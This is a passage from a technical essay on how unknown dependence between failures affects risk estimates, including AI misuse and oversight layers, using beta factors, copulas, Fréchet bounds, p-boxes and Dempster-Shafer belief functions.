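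Common causes raise the risk only where safeguards back one another up. When any single failure is enough to cause harm, as in the safety case whose ten claims must all be true, positive dependence lowers the risk, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves. If two steps must both work and each fails 10% of the time, a β of 0.5 cuts the chance of at least one failure from 19% to about 15%.

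The beta factor is crude for three or more layers, since it ignores causes that defeat some layers but not others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the alpha-factor model instead. Each factor αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail together. For example, 100 failure events among three oversight layers might include 90 in which one layer failed alone, 7 in which two failed and 3 in which all three failed. If each layer fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is about 0.5% under the NRC's formula. The matching beta factor is 0.1, which gives about 1.1% because it assumes that every shared failure defeats all three layers. If the layers failed independently, the chance would be 0.1%.

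The NRC's 2025 handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when information on common causes is limited, as it is in AI. The NRC has a database of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, but it has to pool different types of equipment even so, and it recommends testing how sensitive the results are to the estimates. AI developers have no comparable record of safeguards failing together.

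### Dependence between human errors

Oversight also relies on people, and a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved something may look less carefully. In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for nuclear plants that defines five levels of dependence between successive errors. The table below gives each level's formula for the probability of a second error after a first, where k is the probability that the second person errs when the tasks are independent. The last two columns apply the formulas to two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems.

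| Level | Formula | Second misses, given that the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

All five levels use one formula, a + (1 − a)k, in which the degree of dependence a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When the two people are equally error-prone, a is also the correlation between their errors. The choice of level matters most for reliable people. If k is 0.001, even "low" dependence raises the probability of a second error 51-fold, to 0.051.

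Engineers have used these levels for over four decades, but there is no documented reason for the values. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that Swain and Guttmann themselves recommended revising the values once data became available. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently.

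Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%, above "low" or "moderate" dependence. The evidence is thin because each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The 100% estimate comes from a single student who failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed a *k* of 0.001, a standard value from the nuclear literature, although the students failed the earlier action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true *k* for students was higher, some of the apparent dependence is due to inexperience.

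Under more recent NRC guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts first identify what connects two errors, then estimate how much the connection raises the probability of the second. This is slower than picking a level from a list, but it gives reviewers a reason they can dispute.

### Copulas

Financial losses, delays and numbers of attackers come in amounts, so an analyst needs to know how entire distributions move together. Copulas, which SaferAI considered for its cyber models but left out, are made for this. Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, guarantees that any joint distribution can be split into its marginal distributions and a copula K:

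P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = K(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F₁(x₁) is the probability that X₁ is at most x₁, which is the percentile of x₁ in the distribution of X₁. The copula is therefore a joint distribution of percentiles. A simulation draws a set of linked percentiles from the copula and looks up the matching value in each marginal distribution. Analysts can change the dependence or any single marginal without altering the rest.

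The most familiar choice is the Gaussian copula. To sample from it, a modeller draws normally distributed numbers with chosen correlations and converts them to percentiles. Unless the correlation is perfect, the link between extreme values fades as they become more extreme, which matters when modelling catastrophes. With other, "tail-dependent" copulas, the link persists however extreme the values become.

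Two copulas can have the same correlation and still differ greatly in the tails. Suppose two losses are each normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. Their copula could be Gaussian. Alternatively, a shared cause could put both losses at the same percentile half the time, with the losses independent the rest of the time, which also gives a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the chance that the second loss reaches the stated level if the first one does.

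| Level | Gaussian copula | Shared cause half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Worst 1% | 13% | 50.5% |
| Worst 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

The two models differ by less than a factor of two for ordinary bad years, but by a factor of nine for one-in-a-thousand losses. A standard compromise is the t copula, which multiplies all the normal draws in a run by the same random factor, so that they are occasionally all extreme at once. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how often this happens), the chance in the table would fall toward 25% instead of zero. The Gumbel copula links extremely high values, and the Clayton copula links extremely low ones.

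*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, concludes that a correlation coefficient reveals rather little about how two variables are related unless the form of the dependence is also known. Data on that form are scarcest in the tails. Among 100 paired observations, only one is likely to fall in the worst 1% for the first variable, and a single case can't show whether the chance that the second variable is also in its worst 1% is 13% or 50%. Touzet and colleagues accordingly list the difficulty of selecting a copula as a main drawback of the method. They consider copulas useful when failures are correlated but the modeler doesn't want to claim that one causes another, as when several AI agents fail at once.

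Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, used a Gaussian copula to add up losses across the stages of a hypothetical delivery business, which forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier gave each stage a distribution of errors or delays, replaced some or all of these distributions with AI versions that were usually better but occasionally much worse, and simulated the total. With AI at every stage, the chance of a total above 30 fell from 17% to 5%, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 50 to 63.

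The rise probably comes more from the separate stages than from their dependence, since Perrier gave the AI versions rare extreme failures and the Gaussian copula does little to make such failures coincide. Perrier also modeled the same business with a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with probabilities that depend on its current state. When AI took over, the level that only 5% of outcomes exceed fell from 43 to 31 in the copula model but rose from 91 to 167 in the Markov model. The two models differ in more than their dependence, and the inputs are invented. Still, an adviser who ran only one model would not know that the other gives the opposite result on this measure.

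### A prior over the correlation

Bayesians can respond to an unknown correlation by treating it as one more uncertain quantity, giving it a probability distribution (a prior) and averaging over it. The idea dates back to at least 1982. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* cites an article from that year by Gokhale and Press on how to assess a prior for a correlation coefficient.

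If the two oversight layers each miss 10% of attempts and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. An analyst who considers every ρ from 0 to 1 equally likely has an average ρ of 0.5 and gets 5.5%. A colleague who expects small correlations might use a prior proportional to (1 − ρ)⁸, with an average of 0.1, and get 1.9%. Neither has any data, and their answers differ by a factor of almost three. Because the formula is linear in ρ, the result depends only on the prior's average, so an analyst who picks that average without data is in effect choosing the answer.

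The result of using a flat prior depends on which quantity the prior is flat over, so the choice isn't neutral. In a Gaussian copula, each layer fails when a hidden normal variable crosses a threshold. A flat prior from 0 to 1 on the correlation between these hidden variables gives 3.7% instead of 5.5%. For other pairs of events, some correlations are impossible. In the running example, M and F have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so their correlation must lie between −0.17 and 0.67.

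Putting a prior on ρ is more useful once there is evidence to update it. Suppose testers try the second layer on ten attempts that got past the first, and three get through. The analyst with the flat prior moves from 5.5% to 3.4%, and the colleague moves from 1.9% to 2.2%. If 30 out of 100 get through instead, their estimates become 3.0% and 2.8%, and the disagreement no longer matters much. Someone who had fixed ρ at 0.5 would also have started at 5.5%, but would have stayed there. With a prior, the analyst can therefore learn from test results and still have a single figure to weigh against the cost of another safeguard. The prior also gives a range around that figure, here from 1% to 10%, but readers won't see it if the analyst reports only the average.

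For catastrophic harm, we mostly lack the evidence that would lead the two analysts to agree. More evidence about each layer separately won't help, because it gives no information about ρ.

A prior over correlations also covers only the kinds of dependence that correlations can describe. Ferson and Hajagos (2006), in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, point out that varying a correlation all the way from −1 to +1 can't reproduce the full range of results that nonlinear dependence allows. Similarly, if every pair among the yes-or-no events C, M and F has zero correlation, the chance of harm can still be anything from 0 to 0.02, depending on how often all three occur together. An analyst could extend the prior to cover different copulas or three-way links, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each, again without data.

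## Interval bounds when the dependence is unknown

An analyst with no data on dependence can also calculate bounds on the probability of harm from the marginal probabilities alone, without choosing a joint distribution. If the marginals are correct, the true probability lies within these bounds whatever the dependence is.

### The Fréchet bounds

Take n events with probabilities a₁ to aₙ. The chance that at least one occurs can't be smaller than the largest of these probabilities, because whenever that event occurs, at least one event has occurred. It can't be larger than their sum either, since adding the probabilities counts every case at least once and counts the overlaps several times:

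largest aᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ a₁ + … + aₙ (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1)

The chance that all the events occur can't exceed the smallest of the probabilities, because the least likely event has to be among them. For the lower limit, note that all the events occur unless at least one fails to, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of not occurring, (1 − a₁) + … + (1 − aₙ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives

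a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1) (or 0, if that is negative) ≤ P(all) ≤ smallest aᵢ

George Boole knew at least part of this in 1854. The limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no tighter limits can be derived from the marginals alone.

In the running example, C, M and F have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lower limit is 0, because 0.8 − 2 is negative, and the upper limit is 0.1, so the chance of harm lies in [0, 0.1], compared with 0.01 under independence. Both ends are possible. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases, with C in 50 of them, M in 20 and F in 10. If the 20 cases with M all lie among the 50 with C, and the 10 with F all lie among those 20, harm occurs in 10 cases. If oversight fails only in cases where nobody attempts misuse, harm never occurs. The earlier figures for these marginals, such as 0.002, 0.0218 and 0.045, all fall between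 these limits.

Ferson and colleagues argue in their Sandia report that analysts should by default assume nothing about dependence, rather than assume independence. Following earlier work by Williamson, they attribute the width of a range such as 0 to 10% to missing knowledge, and say that anyone who finds it too wide to be useful should look for evidence that justifies a narrower one. This seems right as a rule for reporting results, but it is less helpful for choosing what to do, because the upper limit depends only on the smallest marginal. If a deterrence program halved P(M) from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk under independence would also halve, but the upper limit would stay at 0.1.

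### Layers of safeguards and lists of threats

Dependence matters far more for some combinations of events than for others. The table shows the limits for three events with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

| | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three occur | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.01 |
| At least one occurs | 0.03 | 0.0589 | 0.06 |

If the events are failures of three safeguards that back one another up, harm requires all three to fail, and the highest possible probability of harm is almost 1,700 times the probability under independence. If the events are three separate threats, any of which is enough to cause harm, the highest possible probability is only twice the lowest, and assuming independence gives a probability close to the highest.

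Unknown dependence widens the bounds proportionally more for the chance that several unlikely events all occur than for the chance that at least one does. The chance that all occur is the probability of their overlap, which the marginals barely restrict. Overlap also lowers the chance that at least one occurs, but never below the probability of the most likely event. If n safeguards each fail with probability p, the chance that all fail is pⁿ under independence and p in the worst case, so each added safeguard multiplies the ratio between the two by 1/p. If n threats each have probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is always between p and np.

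The safety case with ten claims, discussed earlier, belongs with the lists of threats, because any false claim defeats the argument. Its figure under independence is 90.4%, barely above the lowest possible value of 90%, so dropping the independence assumption hardly weakens the case. Dropping it would do more to weaken a case that rests on three redundant monitors.

Ferson and colleagues work through an engineering example that mixes both structures. A tank of compressed air ruptures if the tank is defective, if a certain relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three shutdown components. The input failure rates range from 5 to 100 per million uses. Assuming independence gives about 35 ruptures per million uses, while assuming nothing about the dependencies gives a range of 30 to 140.

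The model has four "or" steps and one "and" step, and nearly all of this width comes from the "and" step, where the pressure switch and the shutdown components must fail together. If these failures are independent, that step contributes about 0.016 ruptures per million, but in the worst case it contributes 100. When Ferson and colleagues dropped their assumption of a weak correlation at this step but kept their other assumptions, the upper limit rose from 35 to 135. An analyst with a limited budget for studying dependence should therefore probably start with the "and" steps that combine unlikely events.

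### Partial knowledge of the dependence

Analysts often know something about dependence even if they can't put a number on it. They may be confident, for example, that two failures with a common cause are at least as likely to occur together as independent ones. For two events with probabilities a and b that are positively dependent in this sense, the limits for both occurring become

ab ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of a and b

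The lower limit is now the independence value. If the dependence can only be negative, perhaps because using one safety system reduces wear on the other, the independence value is the upper limit instead.

With three events, positive dependence has to hold at each step of the chain rule. If M is at least as likely when C occurs, and F is at least as likely when C and M both occur, then

P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M) ≥ P(C) × P(M) × P(F) = 0.01

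and the range for the running example shrinks from [0, 0.1] to [0.01, 0.1]. It isn't enough to assume that no two of the events are negatively dependent. When every pair has zero correlation, the chance of harm can still be zero, as the discussion of priors over correlations mentioned.

The second condition is the doubtful one, since it fails if developers watch capable systems especially closely, as in the earlier case where the chance of harm was 0.002. Assuming positive dependence also doesn't change the upper limit, which is usually the number people worry about.

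To lower the upper limit, an analyst needs evidence about the conditional probabilities. Suppose tests show that oversight misses at most 30% of attempts to misuse a capable system. The probability that C and M both occur is at most 0.2, so the probability of harm is at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the tests showed that oversight misses at most 5%, the limit would be 0.01, which matches the independence value without assuming independence. A causal graph can justify further restrictions of this kind.

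### The Reactor Safety Study's geometric mean

Some users of a risk estimate insist on a single number. For failures with a common cause, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) got one by taking a point between two bounds, a procedure described by Samanta and Mitra (1981) in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*. The lower bound was the product of the separate failure probabilities, and the upper bound was the smallest of them. In ordinary cases, which the study called "loose coupling", its estimate was the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of their product). This is the median of a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) placed symmetrically between them.

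The lower bound here assumes positive dependence, although the study applied the method to all kinds of dependent failure. The Fréchet lower limit was not a practical alternative because it is usually zero, which would make the geometric mean zero too. For the running example, the method gives √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.032.

The method's weakness appears when the number of components grows. Samanta and Mitra use the case of an operator who forgets to reopen valves after maintenance. Suppose that the chance of forgetting any one valve is 0.01:

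| Valves | All left closed, if independent | All left closed, worst case | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Each extra valve cuts the estimate by a factor of ten, even if an operator who forgets one valve usually forgets them all. The lower bound pulls the estimate down, though it is the bound fewest people would believe. Samanta and Mitra point out that the underestimate also gets worse as the individual failures become rarer, so the method is least accurate for equipment that rarely fails.

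They report that an official review of the study, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, called the choice of the geometric mean arbitrary. Their own calculations support this: if the bounds for two valves are the 5% and 95% points of a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one, the median rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the ordinary midpoint. They had no data to favor either distribution, and proposed treating the spread between several distributions as part of the uncertainty.

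The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) defends the study's approach on the grounds that results accurate to about an order of magnitude are good enough for assessing risk. For two valves, the geometric mean meets that standard if the true value lies between the bounds, because each bound is a factor of ten away. With three valves the error could reach a factor of 100, and with four a factor of 1,000.

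In their review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. Where data are lacking, they recommended that analysts state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable", so they did not object to bounds. The Commission partly rejected the study in 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's reputation later recovered because it had identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

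The reviewers' advice to report an interval now looks better than the study's practice of reporting a single value. A value of 0.032 may lead readers to assume that someone measured the dependence, whereas the interval [0.01, 0.1] shows that it is unsettled.

### Uncertain marginals and interval arithmetic

The limits so far assume that the marginals are known exactly, which is rare. Suppose the evidence supports only ranges (again invented) of 0.34 to 0.66 for C, 0.11 to 0.30 for M and 0.046 to 0.168 for F. Interval arithmetic carries such ranges through a calculation. For a product of positive numbers, it multiplies the lower ends to get the lower bound and the upper ends to get the upper bound. If the three events are independent, the chance of harm lies between 0.34 × 0.11 × 0.046 and 0.66 × 0.30 × 0.168, or about [0.0017, 0.033].

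This range assumes that the events are independent but makes no assumption about dependence between the parameters. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, define dependence between intervals as any restriction on which values can occur together. Ordinary interval arithmetic imposes no such restriction, so the range includes the case in which all three estimates are too low at once, whether or not the same experts supplied them. The range doesn't show how likely that case is, so it can't replace an average such as the 0.0175 calculated earlier.

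Also dropping the assumption that the events are independent gives [0, 0.168], since the upper limit is now the highest value allowed for F. Assuming only positive dependence at each step gives [0.0017, 0.168]. Better evidence about C would often make no difference here. If an evaluation cut the highest plausible value for C from 0.66 to 0.4, the upper limit under independence would fall from 0.033 to 0.020, but the limit under unknown dependence would still be 0.168.

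Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide when the same uncertain quantity appears more than once in a formula. Suppose oversight faces two independent attempts and misses each with probability p, which is somewhere in [0.4, 0.6]. The chance that it misses the first and catches the second is p(1 − p). Since 1 − p is also in [0.4, 0.6], multiplying the endpoints gives [0.16, 0.36]. But p and 1 − p can't both be 0.6, as the upper bound would require. The true range is [0.24, 0.25], with the minimum at either end of the interval for p and the maximum at p = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range because it lets the two appearances of p vary separately, even though they are the same number.

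This error always makes the range too wide, so the result is still safe, but it can include impossible values. If two independent events have probabilities a and b, the usual formula for the chance that at least one occurs is a + b − ab. When a and b are both in [0.5, 0.9], naive arithmetic gives a range from 0.19 to 1.55, which includes chances above 100%. Writing the same formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) uses each quantity only once and gives the correct range, [0.75, 0.99].

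For the many formulas that can't be rearranged so neatly, Ferson and colleagues suggest cutting the interval into pieces, evaluating the formula on each piece and combining the results. For p(1 − p), two pieces give [0.20, 0.30] and ten give [0.232, 0.26]. Another option is to try random values of p from the interval, but this can miss the extremes and give too narrow a range.

AI risk models are prone to this problem because a system's general ability affects many steps. In SaferAI's cyber models, for instance, one benchmark score is an input to several factors. If an analyst replaced each factor with a separate interval, the calculation would include combinations that no single score could produce. For large models with many repeated quantities, finding the tightest limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Computing limits that are safe but possibly too wide is much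 faster, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Amounts of harm

Analysts often want to know how bad the harm might be as well as how likely it is. A probability box, or p-box, extends the idea of an interval to a whole distribution, using a lower and an upper curve between which the quantity's cumulative distribution (the chance that it is at most x, for every x) must lie. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, builds one for the cost of a livestock disease outbreak, given that it costs at least 5 million, at most 20 million and 10 million on average. The chance that an outbreak costs more than 15 million is then at most 50%. If it were higher, the average would exceed 10 million, because no outbreak costs less than 5 million.

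Software can now do much of the arithmetic. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) describes how a programmer can specify a p-box by naming a distribution and giving an interval for each parameter, such as a normal distribution with a mean between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2. The program can then add or multiply p-boxes much as it would ordinary numbers.

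Adding two losses raises the question of dependence again. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked what the separate distributions of two quantities imply about their sum when nothing is known about how they are related, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981. Let F₁(x) and F₂(y) be the chances that the two losses are at most x and at most y. The chance that their sum is at most z has these limits:

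- Lower limit: the largest value of F₁(x) + F₂(z − x) − 1 over all x, or 0 if that is negative.
- Upper limit: the smallest value of F₁(x) + F₂(z − x) over all x, or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Suppose that each of two losses is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that a total above 1.5 would be a disaster. For any x between 0.5 and 1, the probability that the first loss is at most x and the second is at most 1.5 − x is at least x + (1.5 − x) − 1 = 0.5. The total is then at most 1.5, so the probability of a disaster is at most 0.5. The Fréchet bounds give the same result. A total above 1.5 requires at least one loss above 0.75, and each loss exceeds 0.75 with probability 0.25, so the probability of a disaster is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

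| How the two losses are related | Chance that the total exceeds 1.5 |
|---|---|
| The second is always 1 minus the first | 0 |
| Independent | 0.125 |
| Always equal | 0.25 |
| Worst case | just under 0.5 |

The worst case has a correlation below the maximum. When the losses are always equal, disasters occur half as often as they could, because the largest losses coincide and produce totals far above the 1.5 needed. In the worst case, both losses are above 0.5 about half the time, and within that half, larger first losses are paired with smaller second ones so that the total is always just over 1.5. The correlation is then no higher than about 0.75. Some analysts make their variables as strongly correlated as possible and treat the result as an upper bound. Ferson and colleagues warn against this, and in the example it would understate the worst-case probability by half.

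Knowing that the dependence is positive helps less with amounts than with events. Two losses have "positive quadrant dependence" if, for any pair of thresholds, the chance that both losses are at or below their thresholds is at least as high as it would be under independence. Both losses are then at or below 0.75 at least 56% of the time, and both are above it at least 6% of the time, so the chance of a disaster is between about 0.06 and 0.44. The lower limit is half the independence figure, whereas for events the two were equal. The assumption is also stronger than it sounds, since even a correlation of 0.999 doesn't guarantee it.

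In 1990, Williamson and Downs adapted Makarov's limits to p-boxes and gave practical algorithms for computing them. For a sum, the lower limit uses the lower curves of the two p-boxes, and the upper limit uses the upper curves. If an analyst knows only the lowest and highest values of one loss, its dependence on the other usually doesn't affect the limits. Suppose the first loss is between 0 and 1 but its distribution is unknown, and the second is uniform as before. The chance that the total exceeds 1.5 is then between 0 and 0.5, whether or not the analyst assumes independence.

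P-boxes can lose information, because two curves can't hold everything an analyst knows. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) shows that a joint p-box built from several p-boxes is in general only an outer approximation, meaning that it also admits distributions that the original information excludes. Suppose an analyst knows only that two losses each lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The total then averages 1, so it can exceed 1.5 at most two-thirds of the time. But if the analyst converts each loss to a p-box and applies the formulas above, the upper limit is 100%, because the curves don't record that the averages are exactly 0.5. Analysts can avoid this by tracking the averages separately.

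### Models without a simple formula

Analysts' risk models are often simulations, and nobody can work out limits for these by hand. Iskandar's method is meant for such models. It cuts the distribution of each uncertain input into slices and finds the lowest and highest output for every combination of slices. It then searches for the probabilities of these combinations that make a bad outcome most likely, and for those that make it least likely, while keeping each input's own distribution fixed. Both searches are linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

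Iskandar applies the method to a decision about how many animals to test in an imported herd. The uncertain inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak, and two measures of the test's accuracy. If all four are independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 0.477. Allowing any dependence between the infection rate and the outbreak cost raises the upper limit to 0.502. In the scenario with the widest range, the link between these two inputs and the test's accuracy is unknown, and the upper limit is 0.525.

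These changes are small compared with those in the running example, where dropping independence raised the upper limit from 0.033 to 0.168. A probability that may already be near one half can at most about double, while one that requires several unlikely events to coincide can grow many times over. In the herd example, most of the interval's width comes from not knowing the separate distributions. Small differences between the scenarios are also somewhat suspect. In one comparison, replacing a specified dependence with an unknown one lowers the upper limit from 0.463 to 0.462. Exact bounds can't become tighter when an analyst assumes less, so this is presumably an approximation error.

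The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Four inputs with 20 slices each make 160,000. Ten inputs, as in SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, would make nearly 10 million with only five slices each, and 20 inputs would make about 95 trillion. Iskandar suggests examining a sample of the combinations instead of all of them. That would make larger models feasible, but the sample might miss the combinations that produce the worst outcomes, so the result would no longer be a guaranteed bound.

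## Belief functions: separating evidence from ignorance

An analyst can read a range of 0.34 to 0.66 for C, the event that the AI system can give dangerous help, as a division of the evidence into three weights. A weight of 0.34 supports C, 0.34 contradicts it, and the remaining 0.32 represents ignorance. Dempster-Shafer theory provides rules for calculating with such weights. In ordinary probability theory, any weight withheld from an event must go to its opposite, but in Dempster-Shafer theory the analyst can leave it uncommitted. Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 1976 book, building on mathematics that the statistician Arthur Dempster published in 1967.

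### Weight on sets of outcomes

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes using the theory to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Lohn introduces the theory with the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen one side with a star and two blank sides, but has not seen the other three.

A mass function gives weights to sets of possible outcomes, and the weights add up to 1. For the die, {star} gets 1/6, {blank} gets 2/6 and {star, blank} gets 3/6. The 3/6 stays on the pair because the observer has no basis for dividing it. Two quantities then follow for any event A:

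- Belief in A is the total weight of the sets that lie entirely within A.
- Plausibility of A is the total weight of the sets that overlap A, which equals 1 minus the belief in "not A".

A star therefore has a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6. If only single outcomes carry weight, belief and plausibility are equal, and the result is an ordinary probability.

The theory is most useful when evidence bears on a question indirectly. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This justifies a belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt, but not a belief of 0.2 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness provides no information either way.

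### The same belief with a 250-fold difference in probability

For a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, a belief function consists of three weights: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. Lohn converts this triplet into a probability by dividing the first weight by the sum of the first two. The die's triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6), which gives a probability of 1/3.

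In one forecasting study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that the two groups could nevertheless hold the same belief:

| Group | For (belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

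With these triplets, the groups would agree on the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, since the study didn't collect triplets. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the skeptics expected sweeping changes to be slow.

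The example also depends on the conversion formula, which ignores the weight on ignorance. The concerned group's 0.25 uses only 0.2% of the total weight, and moving 0.001 from "against" to "ignorance" would double it to 0.5. Another common formula, the pignistic transformation, divides the weight on each set equally among its members. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, describes it as the step that turns belief functions into probabilities for decisions. This formula gives the skeptics 0.25 and the concerned group 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold.

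### Combining two experts

Lohn's main worked example has two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each weight from one expert by each weight from the other. If the triplets are (a, b, i) and (a′, b′, i′), the products sort into four groups:

- for: aa′ + ai′ + ia′
- against: bb′ + bi′ + ib′
- ignorance: ii′
- conflict: ab′ + ba′

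Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three totals by 1 minus the conflict, so they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule, an alternative from the 1980s, adds the conflict to ignorance.

The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%. If these percentages represent ignorance, the triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). There is then no conflict, and both rules give a belief of 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

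If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.68. The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

In the third treatment, Lohn keeps the remainders as evidence against but considers each expert only 30% reliable. Lohn then multiplies the weights for and against by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which is called discounting. The triplets become (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7).

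| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Evidence against | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

The same two answers can thus produce a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, and the treatment of the remainder usually matters more than the choice of rule. This supports Lohn's recommendation that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Lohn acknowledges that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

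The 0.042 also depends on a hidden assumption about where the experts started. Bayes' theorem gives this figure if both started from a probability of 50% and independent evidence then lowered it to 15% and 20%. If they had started from 5%, their evidence would have raised the probability, and combining it would give about 46%. A reader can't tell from the 15% alone whether the evidence raised or lowered that expert's probability.

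### Zadeh's paradox

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and assigns the tumor 100% belief. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which promotes a rival rule, notes that the result is the same however little weight the doctors give to the tumor.

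Defenders reply that the problem is the input. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both are right about that, only the tumor remains. Denœux notes that problems with Dempster's rule often come from an incorrect or incomplete model. Discounting supports this view. If each doctor is 99% reliable, the rule gives a belief of 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to the tumor. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a software tutorial that draws on a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni, gets a similarly low plausibility of 0.019 for the tumor.

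This reply seems right for the doctors, but it doesn't resolve the worry about discarding conflict. Suppose one expert assigns a weight of 0.99 to catastrophe and 0.01 to no catastrophe, and another does the reverse. Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a belief and plausibility of 0.5. The result is the same as if both experts had given 0.5, so it doesn't show that their weights had a conflict of 0.98. Yager's rule would give a belief of about 0.01 and a plausibility of 0.99.

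Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives a useful way to decide when to discard conflict. Dividing by 1 minus the conflict amounts to assuming that the pieces of evidence don't contradict each other. This is reasonable if contradictory cases are impossible. For example, if two witnesses accuse different people of a murder with one killer, they can't both be reliable. But sometimes a contradiction is a real possibility that the analyst wants to know about, such as a building project whose constraints nobody can meet, and then the assumption is unreasonable.

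### Dependence between sources

Both rules multiply the experts' weights, which assumes that the experts are independent. An analyst who uses belief functions to avoid guessing at the dependence between events therefore has to consider the dependence between experts instead.

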